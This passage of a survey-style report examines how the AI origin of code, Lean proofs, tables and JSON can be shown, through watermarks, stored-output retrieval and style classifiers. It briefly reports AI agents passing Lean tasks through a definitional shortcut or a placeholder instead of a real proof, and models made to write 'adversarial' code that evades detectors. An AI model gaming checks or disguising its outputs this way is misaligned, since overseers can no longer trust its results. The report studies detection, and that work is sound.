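Outsiders can't verify the mark because the same secret key creates and checks it. If a provider gave the key to a customer or a court, the recipient could produce a valid record with any of the 64 labels. If the provider keeps the key, everyone else has to trust its answer. The provider could also mark a fabricated record, and nobody could use the watermark to prove the fabrication. With a digital signature, recipients can check a record without being able to forge one, since they need only the public key. Zeng and colleagues recommend cryptographic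 logs where a trusted system can create them and recipients can check them.

The label also isn't linked to the final patch, the commit, the user or the session, so an intact record from one task would still pass the check if someone presented it with code from another. Because the mark is in the record and not in the code, refactoring the code doesn't affect it, but the record also can't show that the agent wrote the code.

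## Evidence on formal proofs, tables and JSON

Many groups have measured how well watermarks work on Python functions, but nobody seems to have published such a measurement for formal proofs. About ten watermarks exist for tables, and their designers have tested them mostly on a few public datasets. For JSON, SQL and configuration files, the limits of watermarking follow mainly from the rules of the formats and have had little testing.

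### What a proof checker accepts

A Lean file contains statements and instructions for proving them. The instructions are usually tactics, which are commands such as `omega` that build part of a proof automatically. Lean runs the tactics and produces a proof term, a complete derivation in its logic. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of this term. Aryal (2026) explains in *Studying proof data with proof theory* that the kernel never receives the tactics.

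Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, considers this design a natural fit for AI because the term can come from an untrusted source. The kernel accepts the same term from a student, a language model or a blind search, so a proof's correctness doesn't identify its author. Lean also treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so no later theorem can depend on which one the author wrote.

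The kernel also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. In another case, an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, which exposes the placeholder, but someone still has to compare the statement with the intended claim.

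### The choices left in a proof

The one-line proof of `a + b = b + a` in the first section was `Nat.add_comm a b`. Other short proofs include `by omega`, `by ring` and `by rw [Nat.add_comm]`. If a model produced these four proofs equally often, a distortion-free watermark could detect at most 4% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, because each possible output adds at most the false positive rate to the detection rate. A model usually produces one proof more often than the others, which lowers the limit further.

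A slightly longer proof has a few more choices:

```lean
theorem double_pos (n : Nat) (hn : 0 < n) : 0 < n + n := by
  have key : n ≤ n + n := Nat.le_add_right n n
  exact Nat.lt_of_lt_of_le hn key
```

The author chose to prove `n ≤ n + n` as a separate step and name it `key`. The proof could also be written without this step as `exact Nat.lt_of_lt_of_le hn (Nat.le_add_right n n)`, and `omega` alone can prove the whole theorem.

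A long development gives its author far more choices, including what to call each lemma, how general to make it, and whether to prove a fact inside a larger proof or as a lemma that others can use. According to *ProofJudge* (2026), reviewers for Mathlib, Lean's main library, assess these choices in addition to correctness. The author can also choose the order of lemmas that don't depend on each other, and ten such lemmas have 3,628,800 possible orders. If a secret key picked one of these orders at random, an unmarked file would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching it, whatever order its author preferred. But the marked file might be unpleasant to read, and moving a single lemma would break an exact match.

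Formal proofs are safer to watermark than programs because software can rerun the proof checker to confirm that the watermarked proof is still valid, whereas a program's tests can miss a new bug. Even so, there appears to be no published watermark for proofs written in Lean, Coq or Isabelle, three widely used proof assistants, and no published test for identifying who or what wrote an individual proof.

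### Origin by declaration

Readers therefore know that a proof came from a model mainly because someone says so. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. Aryal puts the figure at roughly 42%, based on OpenAI's public repository, but counts main results rather than papers.

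Readers can use the checker to confirm these proofs without trusting OpenAI, but the evidence for their origin is OpenAI's own statement. Such a statement may cover only part of the work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an earlier and smaller set of results. The company wrote that its model had generated the mathematical arguments and that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs in Lean. A Lean file from that release could therefore contain human work even though the idea behind the proof came from the model.

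Some declarations of AI use give more detail than any existing detector could. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's gpt-6-astra. It states that agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code, while the author chose the questions, edited the main text and checked the main formal statements. The declaration covers AI's involvement and the models used, but not which model wrote which proof. If it were false, readers could not tell from the Lean code.

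### Style in large proof libraries

Researchers have found differences between human and AI proofs at the level of whole libraries. Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, compared four AI-generated Lean libraries with Mathlib and two other human-written ones. They counted intermediate claims inside proofs, "instances" (declarations that let general theorems apply to a structure automatically) and private declarations, which other files can't use. The table also includes one-off proofs and counterexamples that the Mathlib community keeps outside the main library:

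| Library | Written by | Claims inside proofs, per theorem | Instances | Private declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Mathlib's one-off proofs | People | 0.89 | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 2.7% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 3.2% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 0.8% | 18.7% |
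| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 1.2% | 37.1% |

The number of intermediate claims per theorem would be an unreliable sign of AI authorship, since it is as high in Mathlib's one-off proofs as in Tau Ceti. Private declarations separate human-written from AI-written libraries better. But Asher and Pellegrino call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even when AI drafted some of it, so the comparison may partly measure the effect of human review. They say there are too few libraries to estimate the effect of authorship.

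Aryal used a simple language model trained on Mathlib's source code to study OpenAI's public library of 524 projects. OpenAI's code was harder for the model to predict than Mathlib's, with an AUROC of 0.94, and names accounted for 76% of the gap. The test measures distance from Mathlib's conventions, which human research projects don't follow closely either. When Aryal compared OpenAI's code with such projects, the AUROC fell to 0.74.

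A measure based on proof terms was more reliable. In Lean, stating an intermediate claim makes a proof longer unless the proof uses the claim several times. Aryal measured how much space unnecessary claims took up in each project. This measure distinguished OpenAI's projects from Mathlib with an AUROC of 0.95 and from human research projects with an AUROC of 0.85, though the human research projects came from only two efforts.

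These AUROC values are for projects with at least 20 proofs each and are a much weaker guide to the origin of a single proof. Intermediate claims make 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 26% of proofs in the human research projects and 13% in Mathlib. If OpenAI's model and a human research project were equally likely sources beforehand, finding this trait in one proof therefore makes the model only about one and a half times as likely as the human project.

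### Marks in the digits of a table

Numbers in a table often have digits that nobody needs, and these give a watermark more room than most code does. He, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Generative Tabular Data*, use the part of each number after the decimal point:

1. The software divides the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals and groups neighbouring intervals into pairs.
2. It randomly declares one interval in each pair green.
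3. If a value's fractional part falls in a green interval, the value stays as it is. Otherwise, the software replaces the fractional part with a random number from the nearest green interval.

With ten intervals, for example, 0.47 might become 0.53 if the interval from 0.4 to 0.5 is red and the next one is green. Most of the experiments used 2,000 intervals, and no value could change by more than 0.001. The researchers first rescaled every column of real-world data to a standard deviation of 1, so the largest change was a thousandth of the column's standard deviation.

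About half of the values in an unmarked table fall in green intervals. If all $n$ values in a marked column do, the z-score is

$$z = 2\sqrt{n}\left(1-\tfrac12\right) = \sqrt{n}$$

Sixteen values are enough for a score of 4, whereas the green-list watermark for text needs about 110 choices between two equally likely tokens. Fewer values are enough because the software can set the unused digits freely.

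He, Yu and colleagues tested the mark on 18 tables, made by three generators from six datasets, and measured an AUROC of at least 0.999 on all of them. To check whether the mark made the tables less useful, they trained prediction models on versions with and without it. The largest drop in a model's score was 0.021, from 0.575 to 0.554, and the other drops were at most 0.006.

The mark requires continuous values, and the researchers left out columns where many values clustered at a few points. If a column of ages had a standard deviation of 14 years, each of the 2,000 intervals would be about two and a half days wide, so ages in whole years couldn't carry the mark.

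### Marks in selected cells and whole rows

*TabularMark* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2024) watermarks a table by changing a few secretly chosen cells, for example 300 in one column. For each cell, a secret random seed divides the possible changes into green and red, and the software adds a green one. The detector needs the original table, which it subtracts from the suspect one to count the green differences. It matches rows by comparing the leading digits of several columns, so the rows can be in any order.

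On an artificial table with 300 marked cells, the z-score was 17.3, the highest possible value. In a dataset on forest cover, the mark lowered a classifier's F1 score for one category from 0.888 to 0.887. In a dataset on house prices, it raised a model's squared error from 24.8 to 25.6. Zheng and colleagues could still detect the mark after inserting or deleting rows amounting to 80% of the table. When they randomly altered 40% of the marked column, the z-score fell to 8.67. At 80%, the mark was gone, but a classifier trained on the table was also nearly useless for some categories.

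TabWak, a watermark by Zhu and colleagues, puts a pattern in the random noise that a diffusion model turns into rows of data. The detector has to run the model backwards to find the pattern. *MUSE* (2025) avoids this by generating several candidates for each row and keeping the one that scores best under a secret key.

*Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents TAB-DRW, a watermark that adjusts combinations of values across each row after generation. The adjustments occasionally change a category. In three tables of 5,000 synthetic people, TAB-DRW switched the recorded gender of 26, 27 and 33 people. These switches hardly affect the statistics of synthetic data, but each one would be an error in real patient records.

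### Rounding, sampling and sorting

Zhao and colleagues tested these five watermarks on five public datasets. Truncation and quantization, like rounding, reduce the precision of numbers. The table shows the share of marked 1,000-row tables that each detector found, and the lowest average z-score on any dataset for 5,000-row tables. A table counted as marked if its score exceeded 6. No unmarked table scored above 6.

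| Watermark | Detected, 1,000 rows | Unchanged | Some rows deleted | Rows shuffled | Truncated | Quantized | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green intervals | 91–100% | 16.5 | 15.7 | 16.5 | 14.7 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| TabularMark | 71–91% | 17.3 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TabWak | 4–100% | 10.4 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| MUSE | 78–100% | 14.8 | 14.0 | 14.8 | 10.4 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
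| TAB-DRW | 100% | 29.6 | 28.0 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.0 | 20.4 |

TAB-DRW scores best in every column, but its designers ran the comparison and built most of the rival versions themselves. Sorting the rows barely weakens any of the watermarks, because none of the detectors relies on row order.

Deleting rows at random has a limited effect because the score grows with the square root of the number of rows, so a random quarter of a table keeps about half of the score. The number of rows needed for detection depends mostly on the data. By the same square-root rule, the green intervals would reach a score of 6 with about 680 rows of Adult, a census dataset with many categories and whole numbers, but with only about six rows of Magic, a set of continuous readings from a gamma-ray telescope.

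Reduced precision is a bigger threat, especially to TabularMark, which scored between 0 and 3.0 on every dataset after quantization. Truncation didn't change the green-interval score on two of the datasets, probably because it left the marked values there untouched. The damage depends on how coarse the rounding is compared with the mark, so rounding to a tenth of a standard deviation erases a mark that uses intervals a two-thousandth of a standard deviation wide.

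He, Yu and colleagues found that their mark survived noise on 95% of the cells, whereas Zhao and colleagues reported a score of zero. The difference would make sense if Zhao and colleagues added noise to all the numeric cells. Noise moves a value to an effectively random interval, so about half of the affected values stay green. With 5% of the cells untouched, the green share is 52.5%, which still gives a z-score of 4 in a table with 6,400 values. If noise changes every value, the green share falls to 50% and the signal disappears.

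Studies also disagree about the effect of deleting columns. Zhao and colleagues found that it reduced TabWak's score to zero on one dataset, while *RaMark* (2026) reports that TabWak and MUSE remain easy to detect after columns are deleted. Speed may also matter to anyone checking many files. TabWak's detector took 22 to 35 seconds per 1,000 rows on a powerful graphics processor, while the other detectors took less than a second on an ordinary one.

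Cui and Bi (2026) propose a watermark that also works on categorical values and report reliable detection from as little as one row (*Observation-Level Watermarking and Detection for Tabular Data*). A single row can carry that much signal only if it could plausibly have held many other values, which rules out a row with just a country and a yes-or-no answer.

A detected mark doesn't always mean that AI made the table, because the green intervals, TabularMark and TAB-DRW can mark real measurements as easily as generated ones. The mark identifies the key holder who released the table. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues used a specialised table generator, so it doesn't show whether the marks would work as well on a table that a chatbot writes as text, which may copy its numbers from the prompt.

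### JSON and constrained decoding

*SSG* (2026) lists JSON, SQL and HTML among typical low-entropy outputs. Developers often reduce the choices further with a schema, which specifies a record's fields and the type of each value. Constrained decoding forces the model to follow the schema. Before each token, the software finds which tokens could still lead to a valid record, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. If only one token is possible, its probability becomes 1, and even a strong boost for green tokens has no effect.

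Suppose a company uses a model to turn customers' emails into records like this one:

```json
{"ticket": 5821, "category": "billing", "priority": "high", "refund": 40.00, "summary": "Customer was charged twice and wants one payment returned."}
```

The ticket number and the refund come from the email. The schema allows a few categories, and one clearly fits the email. The choice between "medium" and "high" priority may be close, but a watermark that influenced it would change how the company treats the customer.

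The format leaves some choices that don't affect the meaning. The five fields can appear in 120 orders. A space is optional in nine places after a colon or comma, which gives 512 combinations. The refund can be 40, 40.0 or 40.00. Together these choices allow $120 \times 512 \times 3 = 184{,}320$ versions of the same record, or about 17.5 bits. A secret key could select one of them, but irregular spacing would look strange, and many constrained decoders fix the order and spacing anyway.

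These bits are also easy to lose. RFC 8785, an internet specification from 2020, defines a canonical form for JSON. It removes the optional spaces, sorts the fields by name and writes every number in a standard way:

```json
{"category":"billing","priority":"high","refund":40,"summary":"Customer was charged twice and wants one payment returned.","ticket":5821}
```

All 184,320 versions have the same canonical form, so converting to it removes any mark in the formatting. The canonical form is useful for signatures, because a hash computed from it stays the same when another program changes the layout.

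Only the summary can still carry a mark, but its nine words are far too few for a token-level watermark. If each summary contained five even choices between two words, a green-list watermark would need 22 summaries to reach a score of 4. Le and colleagues argue that sentence-level marks suit constrained writing tasks better than token-level ones. If a quarter of the regions are valid, as in SemStamp, ten summaries in a row would all fall in valid regions by chance about once in a million times. Both methods need a collection of summaries, so someone who receives a single record can't use them.

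SQL queries allow similar choices. A query with three conditions joined by `AND` can list them in six orders, enough to encode about 2.6 bits, and the writer can also choose short names for tables or put keywords in capitals. A formatter usually standardizes the capitals but keeps the names and the order of the conditions, so structural watermarks for code might also work on long queries. Configuration files can contain comments, and many formats allow settings in any order. In some, however, the order matters. Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so swapping two rules to carry a mark could let in traffic that the administrator meant to block.

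## Tests of detection by stored outputs and by style

When a model copies an invoice into a fixed JSON format, there is almost no room for a watermark, but the provider could still use retrieval-based detection, which means keeping a copy of the record and recognising it later. Style classifiers, which look for habits typical of models, don't need a watermark either.

### Searching a provider's stored outputs

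Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed retrieval as a way to recognise AI-written prose even after someone has reworded it:

1. The provider stores every output of its model.
2. When someone submits a text, the software searches the store for the most similar entry.
3. The software reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The provider sets the threshold by testing human-written texts.

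The researchers tried two search methods. One compares meanings, using a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers. The other, BM25, is a standard search-engine formula that ranks entries by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. The software then scores the best entry by its word overlap with the query.

In a store of 9,000 answers by three models, searching by word overlap recognised 95.2% of the answers by GPT-2 XL after heavy rewording, compared with 75.4% for searching by meaning. The green-list watermark was detected in only 55.8% of the same reworded answers. All figures are for a false positive rate of 1%.

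A larger test used a store of 15 million passages generated by the model T5-XXL. At the same false positive rate, the search by word overlap recognised 97.3% of reworded book-style passages and 80.4% of reworded Wikipedia-style ones. With only a million passages in the store, the rates were 98.3% and 90.0%. Unedited outputs always match, because the store contains an exact copy.

Short texts were much harder to recognise. The search recognised fewer than a quarter of reworded texts when it had only 20 tokens, and the rate rose with length until it levelled off at about 50 tokens. Krishna and colleagues warn that detection may be impossible for very short outputs and for tasks with few possible answers.

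These results are from 2023 and concern prose by models that are now old. A survey from later that year, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, cites a finding that five rounds of rewording can reduce the accuracy of retrieval by 75%. It adds that the rewording may have changed the meaning of the texts. No one appears to have published a test of retrieval on code that a provider's model wrote for its users. The closest evidence comes from research on copied code.

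### Search methods for copied code

Winnowing is the established technique for finding copied code and the basis of MOSS, a widely used plagiarism checker. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* describes a standard version:

1. Remove comments, spaces and other inessential parts of the file.
2. Compute a short hash of every run of five characters.
3. Look at the hashes four at a time and keep the smallest of each four. These are the file's fingerprints.
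4. Compare two files by the share of their fingerprints that they have in common.

Four neighbouring runs of five characters cover eight characters, so two files that share eight characters in a row share at least one fingerprint. A changed variable name affects only the fingerprints near it.

The study tested how well such a search finds the source of a fragment among 100,000 code files. The files came from a model's training data, but searching stored outputs would be much the same task. Half of the time, the researchers replaced some of the recurring names in the fragment with random strings. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, an average in which each search scores 100% if the right file comes first, 50% if it comes second, and so on. The hybrid method uses a neural network to pick 100 candidates and then ranks them by winnowing.

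| Length of fragment | Winnowing | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| 120 tokens | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| 480 tokens | 97.8% | 99.3% |

A 60-token fragment is about six lines long, roughly a small complete function. OLMoTrace, which looks for exact matches, scored only 44.3% at this length, because every renamed variable interrupts the match. The hybrid method is also much faster than plain winnowing on large collections, because its search time grows with the logarithm of the number of files, while winnowing's grows almost in proportion to that number.

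The search ignored fingerprints that occur in more than 0.5% of files, to save time and reduce noise. When the researchers lowered this limit to 0.1%, the hybrid method's average score fell from 71.8% to 32.5%. Common fragments are weak evidence of a shared source, but short programs may consist mostly of them.

In this experiment, the right file was always in the collection. The scores therefore measure how often a search finds a source that is in the collection, but not how often it would report a match for code that someone wrote independently.

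Wang, Akins and colleagues (2023), in *Student Mastery or AI Deception?*, came closer to testing retrieval on code. They mixed student and ChatGPT solutions to four introductory programming questions, then compared them using MOSS and a similar tool, JPlag. They flagged a submission as AI-written if its closest match was a known ChatGPT solution and the similarity was at least 70% in MOSS or 90% in JPlag.

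Detection was weak when 5% of the 100 submissions came from ChatGPT and much better when half of them did. ChatGPT writes a new version at each request, but a pool with more of these versions is more likely to contain similar ones. A provider's store would contain the exact version the student received, so searching it should find unedited solutions more reliably than this test did.

A plagiarism checker has nothing to match AI-written code against if its pool contains no AI solutions. *Argus* makes this point about courses where each student gets different code from a model. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) describes an experiment in which MOSS scored ChatGPT's solutions as less similar to students' solutions than the students' solutions were to each other.

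### People who write the same function as the model

A match in the store shows that the model once produced the text, but someone else may have written the same text independently. This practically never happens with a 300-word essay, but it could happen often with the function `all_below` from the first section, since many programmers would write `return all(x < limit for x in nums)`.

The strict grammars of programming languages explain only part of the repetition in code. Casalnuovo (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, found that people also choose to write code more repetitively than English. *On the Lexical Distinguishability of Source Code* (2015) cites work by Gabel and Su, who looked for token sequences of a fixed length that occur in only one project and found that software generally lacks them.

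Whole functions also recur. According to *Stack Overflow in Github* (2017), almost 4 million Python functions on GitHub, more than 1% of those examined, had exactly the same tokens as a snippet on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Programmers had no doubt copied many of these, so the figure overstates how often functions match by coincidence. But all of them date from before AI coding assistants, and any that a model has since reproduced would now match a provider's stored outputs.

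Bayes' rule shows how much a match is worth. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the provider's model or another AI system wrote the code. Let $s$ be the share of AI outputs that the store contains, and $c$ the chance that human-written code matches some entry by coincidence. If nobody has edited the code, the probability that AI wrote it, given a match, is

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)\,c}$$

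Suppose that human and AI authorship are equally likely before the check and that the store contains every AI output. If 30% of human-written functions of this kind would match the store by chance, the probability that a matching function was written by AI is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.15)$, or 77%. If only one in 10,000 would match by chance, the probability is 99.99%. The table adds cases with a lower prior probability and an incomplete store. All the numbers are invented.

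| AI-written beforehand | AI outputs in the store | Chance match for human code | AI-written, given a match | AI-written, given no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | all | 30% | 77% | 0% |
| 50% | all | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 0% |
| 5% | all | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| 5% | all | 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 57% | 46% |
| 50% | 40% | 1 in 10,000 | 99.98% | 38% |

A match between a distinctive file and a stored output is strong evidence that AI wrote the file, even if the store is incomplete. But if the store is incomplete, the lack of a match shows little. A match on a common function is also weak evidence if AI-written code is rare.

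A coincidental match also becomes more likely as the store grows. Suppose a model gives one particular version of a function once in 1,000 requests for the same task. After 50 requests, the store has a 5% chance of containing this version. After 1,000 requests, the chance is 63%, and a person who writes that version independently will probably match. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting a search to the period when the text could have been generated, for example the weeks between the start of an assignment and its deadline. This would exclude most of the irrelevant entries. A provider could also estimate the rate of coincidental matches directly, by checking how much human code from before the model existed matches its store.

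Retrieval has a great advantage over a watermark because it can also use details from the prompt. Someone who hadn't seen an invoice would never produce a record with the same random 128-bit identifier by chance, but a clerk with the same invoice and template would copy it from the invoice. A match therefore rules out authors who didn't have the information in the prompt, but not colleagues who did.

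The store can also contain text that did not originate with the model. Language models sometimes repeat human writing that they memorised in training, such as the Gettysburg Address, so Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the training data as well. Coding agents create a similar problem. An agent that changes one function may output the whole file again, including the parts that a person wrote. Those parts would also match unless the store separated new lines from repeated ones.

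### Storage, privacy and missing records

Storage space is a minor obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month. At 500 tokens per visit, that makes a trillion tokens a month, or about 5 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard disk. Searching 15 million entries took a second on an ordinary 14-core processor. They expected searching a month of ChatGPT's output to take 130 seconds and noted that many computers could share the work.

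Privacy is harder to protect, because each answer reveals whether someone has generated a given text. The researchers propose that the service answer only yes or no, limit the number of queries, and admit only trusted users such as teachers. Predictable outputs increase the risk. If an outsider knew every field of a customer's record except one, they could submit the record with each possible value and see which version matched.

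Customers may also want the provider to delete their data. EU data protection law gives people a right to this, although Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI text could justify an exception. At the time, OpenAI kept conversations for 30 days when users had opted out of saving their history. That would be long enough to check recent homework, but reviewers often ask about source files that are several years old.

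Each provider can search only its own store, so someone who doesn't know which model to suspect would have to ask every provider. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, can run on a private computer, where no provider keeps a record. This gap matters especially for code, since many programmers can run such models themselves. Not all providers have to keep a searchable store, because the EU's code of practice on marking AI content makes logging optional.

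A provider could learn more from a match with a stored output than from most watermarks, because the stored entry could include the date, model version, account and prompt. The person who asked for the check would have to trust the provider about these details, unless the provider had also signed a record of the session.

### Classifiers based on likelihood

Some style classifiers use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. DetectGPT, which was designed for prose, makes many slightly altered copies of a text and compares their probabilities with that of the original. AI text tends to be more probable than its altered copies, because the model that wrote it favoured probable words. The difference is smaller for human writing. DetectCodeGPT applies the same idea to code, making the copies by inserting spaces and line breaks.

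Forced tokens weaken this signal, as they weaken a watermark, because a difference can appear only where more than one token would work. Unlike a watermark, this signal has no secret key to amplify it.

Even for prose, the method was unreliable in early tests. Krishna and colleagues found that, at a false positive rate of 1%, DetectGPT detected 70.3% of texts by GPT-2 XL but only 14.3% of those by the larger OPT-13B. On *AICD Bench*, a large test of code, a faster successor called Fast-DetectGPT had a macro F1 of 0.450, slightly below the 0.457 for random guessing. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for human and AI code.

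### Classifiers trained on code

Other classifiers start from a neural network already trained on a lot of code, such as CodeBERT. Researchers train it further on programs labelled as written by people or by models. The network learns which names, comments and layouts distinguish the two groups, so researchers don't have to specify them.

The collections of examples have grown quickly. *CoDet-M4* (2025) is one of the earlier large ones. *AICD Bench* describes a predecessor with nearly 500,000 samples in Python, Java and C++ from five small code models, followed by Droid, with about a million samples from 43 models in seven languages. It extends Droid to 2 million samples from 77 models in nine languages.

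Its main experiment trained detectors on solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++. The test added other languages, such as Go and PHP, and other kinds of code, such as research code and general-purpose software. The table gives the average over all the detectors:

| Kind of code | Language | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.63 |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | 0.42 |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | 0.21 |
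| Unfamiliar | Familiar | 0.20 |

The kind of code mattered more than the programming language. Many detectors had learned to recognise features of programming contests, such as the line `class Solution`, which have little to do with whether AI wrote the code. Research code also tends to have long comments, while contest solutions have few.

The averages include detectors that failed completely. Six of the simpler ones scored exactly 0.180 on the whole test. Judging by the scores for other simple strategies, about 22% of the test programs were AI-written, so a detector that flagged every program would score 0.180. These six therefore probably flagged every human-written program as AI-written. The best neural detector scored 0.341, still lower than random guessing would score.

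Better training can recover much of the loss. SemEval, an annual competition in language processing, set almost the same task in 2026. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports that about 457,000 of the 500,000 training samples were in Python. The test again included unfamiliar languages and kinds of code. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a detector to give the same answer when the names in a program change. It reached a macro F1 of 0.993 on familiar data and 0.845 on the test, far better than the detectors in AICD Bench, but this score doesn't measure how many human authors the detector would wrongly flag.

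### Edited code, new models and commits

Programs written jointly by people and models are especially hard to classify. *AICD Bench* also tested detectors on four categories: human code, AI code, hybrid code that a model had completed or rewritten, and "adversarial" code from models instructed or trained to write like people. The best detector recognised 78% of AI programs and 72% of adversarial ones, but it labelled 58% of hybrid programs as fully AI-written. It also put 23% of human programs in one of the other three categories. *Argus* cites a finding that small edits meant to disguise a program's origin significantly reduce detection.

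New models reduce detectors' accuracy less in some tests than in others. On CodeMirage, an earlier collection of code by ten models, some trained detectors had F1 scores above 0.8 for models they had not seen and for paraphrased code. Identifying the source is harder. When *AICD Bench* tested whether detectors could attribute code to people or to one of 11 model families, the average macro F1 was 0.149 for models in the training data and 0.046 for new ones. The best detector correctly identified 81% of programs by OpenAI's models but only 18% of those by Google's Gemini models.

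Accuracy is a poor guide in this task because people wrote most of the code, including 88.4% of the programs in the competition's version. With standard training, Chauhan and Nur's classifier had an accuracy of 88.4% but a macro F1 of 0.086, about what it would get by labeling every program human. *Code Fingerprints* reports reliable results on an easier task, where each program was written by one of four known AI models.

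Commits in real projects contain information that isolated functions lack. Horikawa and colleagues achieved an AUROC of 0.859 on commits, mostly because coding agents wrote longer messages and made larger changes. In a typical project, Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words, against 10 for people's. The AUROC was 0.716 when they used only the changed code.

Such habits can disappear when a tool changes. After GitHub's Copilot agent began using one standard message less often, the AUROC for its commits fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months. Agents absent from the training data were also hard to detect. For Claude Code, one detector had an AUROC of 0.702. Another, which relied on word frequencies, had an AUROC of 0.524, barely better than chance.

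General-purpose models are now good at recognising AI prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that they rarely flag fully human documents and that their accuracy correlates with their general ability at 0.94. The results for code are less impressive. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a macro F1 of 0.623 on a sample of AICD Bench's main test, better than any of the trained detectors. But on commits, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol had an AUROC similar to that of simple statistical detectors.

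People aren't reliable either. Wang and colleagues showed ten instructors and teaching assistants 32 solutions, 14 of them by ChatGPT. On average, the participants recognised 69% of the AI solutions and wrongly flagged 22% of the student ones. Individual F1 scores ranged from 40% to 100%.

### Estimating how much code AI writes

A classifier that is too unreliable to judge one function can still give a good estimate for millions of functions, provided that its error rates are known. Simone Daniotti and colleagues used this approach in *Who is using AI to code?*, the source of the 29% estimate in the first section. The first version of the paper, from 2025, describes the design:

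1. The researchers collected about 4,000 Python functions by people. Most were from 2018, before capable AI tools existed.
2. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. This gave them human and AI functions that did the same job.
3. They trained a classifier based on GraphCodeBERT, a network that also takes into account how data moves between a program's variables. It reached an AUROC of 0.964 on functions held back from training.
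4. They applied the classifier to 31 million functions from GitHub and corrected the result for its errors. They included only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines.

Let $t$ be the classifier's true positive rate, $f$ its false positive rate and $y$ the actual share of AI functions. The share that the classifier flags is then

$$d = t\,y + f\,(1-y)$$

and solving for $y$ gives

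$$y = \frac{d - f}{t - f}$$

As an invented example, suppose that people wrote 700,000 functions and AI wrote 300,000, and that the classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 270,000 AI functions and 70,000 human ones, or 34% of the total. The formula gives $(0.34 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10)$, or 30%, which is the correct share. But about one in five flags is wrong, and the formula can't show which ones, so the accurate total wouldn't help a programmer accused of using AI.

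A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct mistakes in the assumed true and false positive rates. In the example, where the detector flagged 34% of the functions, AI would have written 25% of them if the actual false positive rate were 15%, or 40% if the actual true positive rate were instead 70%.

Code written before AI tools existed provides a check on the false positive rate, because any function flagged as AI-written in it is a false positive. The corrected estimate for the United States was about 0% in 2020 and rose sharply after the releases of GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. This is good evidence that the classifier detects AI use, but weaker evidence about its false positive rate on recent human code, because human coding style may have changed since the older code was written.

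There is no comparable check on the true positive rate. All the AI functions in the training data came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. If the classifier recognises other companies' models less often, the estimates are too low, especially in countries where those models are popular. This could explain part of the gap between the United States (30.1% in the first version) and China (11.7%). The researchers also note that many Chinese programmers use a different code-hosting site.

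In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), leaving out some of the test texts reduced one detector's measured true positive rate from 89.9% to 72.5%. Using the higher figure would have made the estimated share of AI text about 20% too low. The study also found that false positives cluster on particular websites, probably because the detector reacts to their page templates. In code, a project's standard layout could have the same effect, so a thousand functions from one project are weaker evidence than a thousand from different projects.

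Counting the labels that tools leave behind avoids classifier errors but misses unlabelled code. The result also depends on which labels researchers count. Khosravani and Mockus found that a count based on pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change, would miss 79% of the projects whose commits showed use of Claude Code. A count based on commits would miss nearly all the projects that use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

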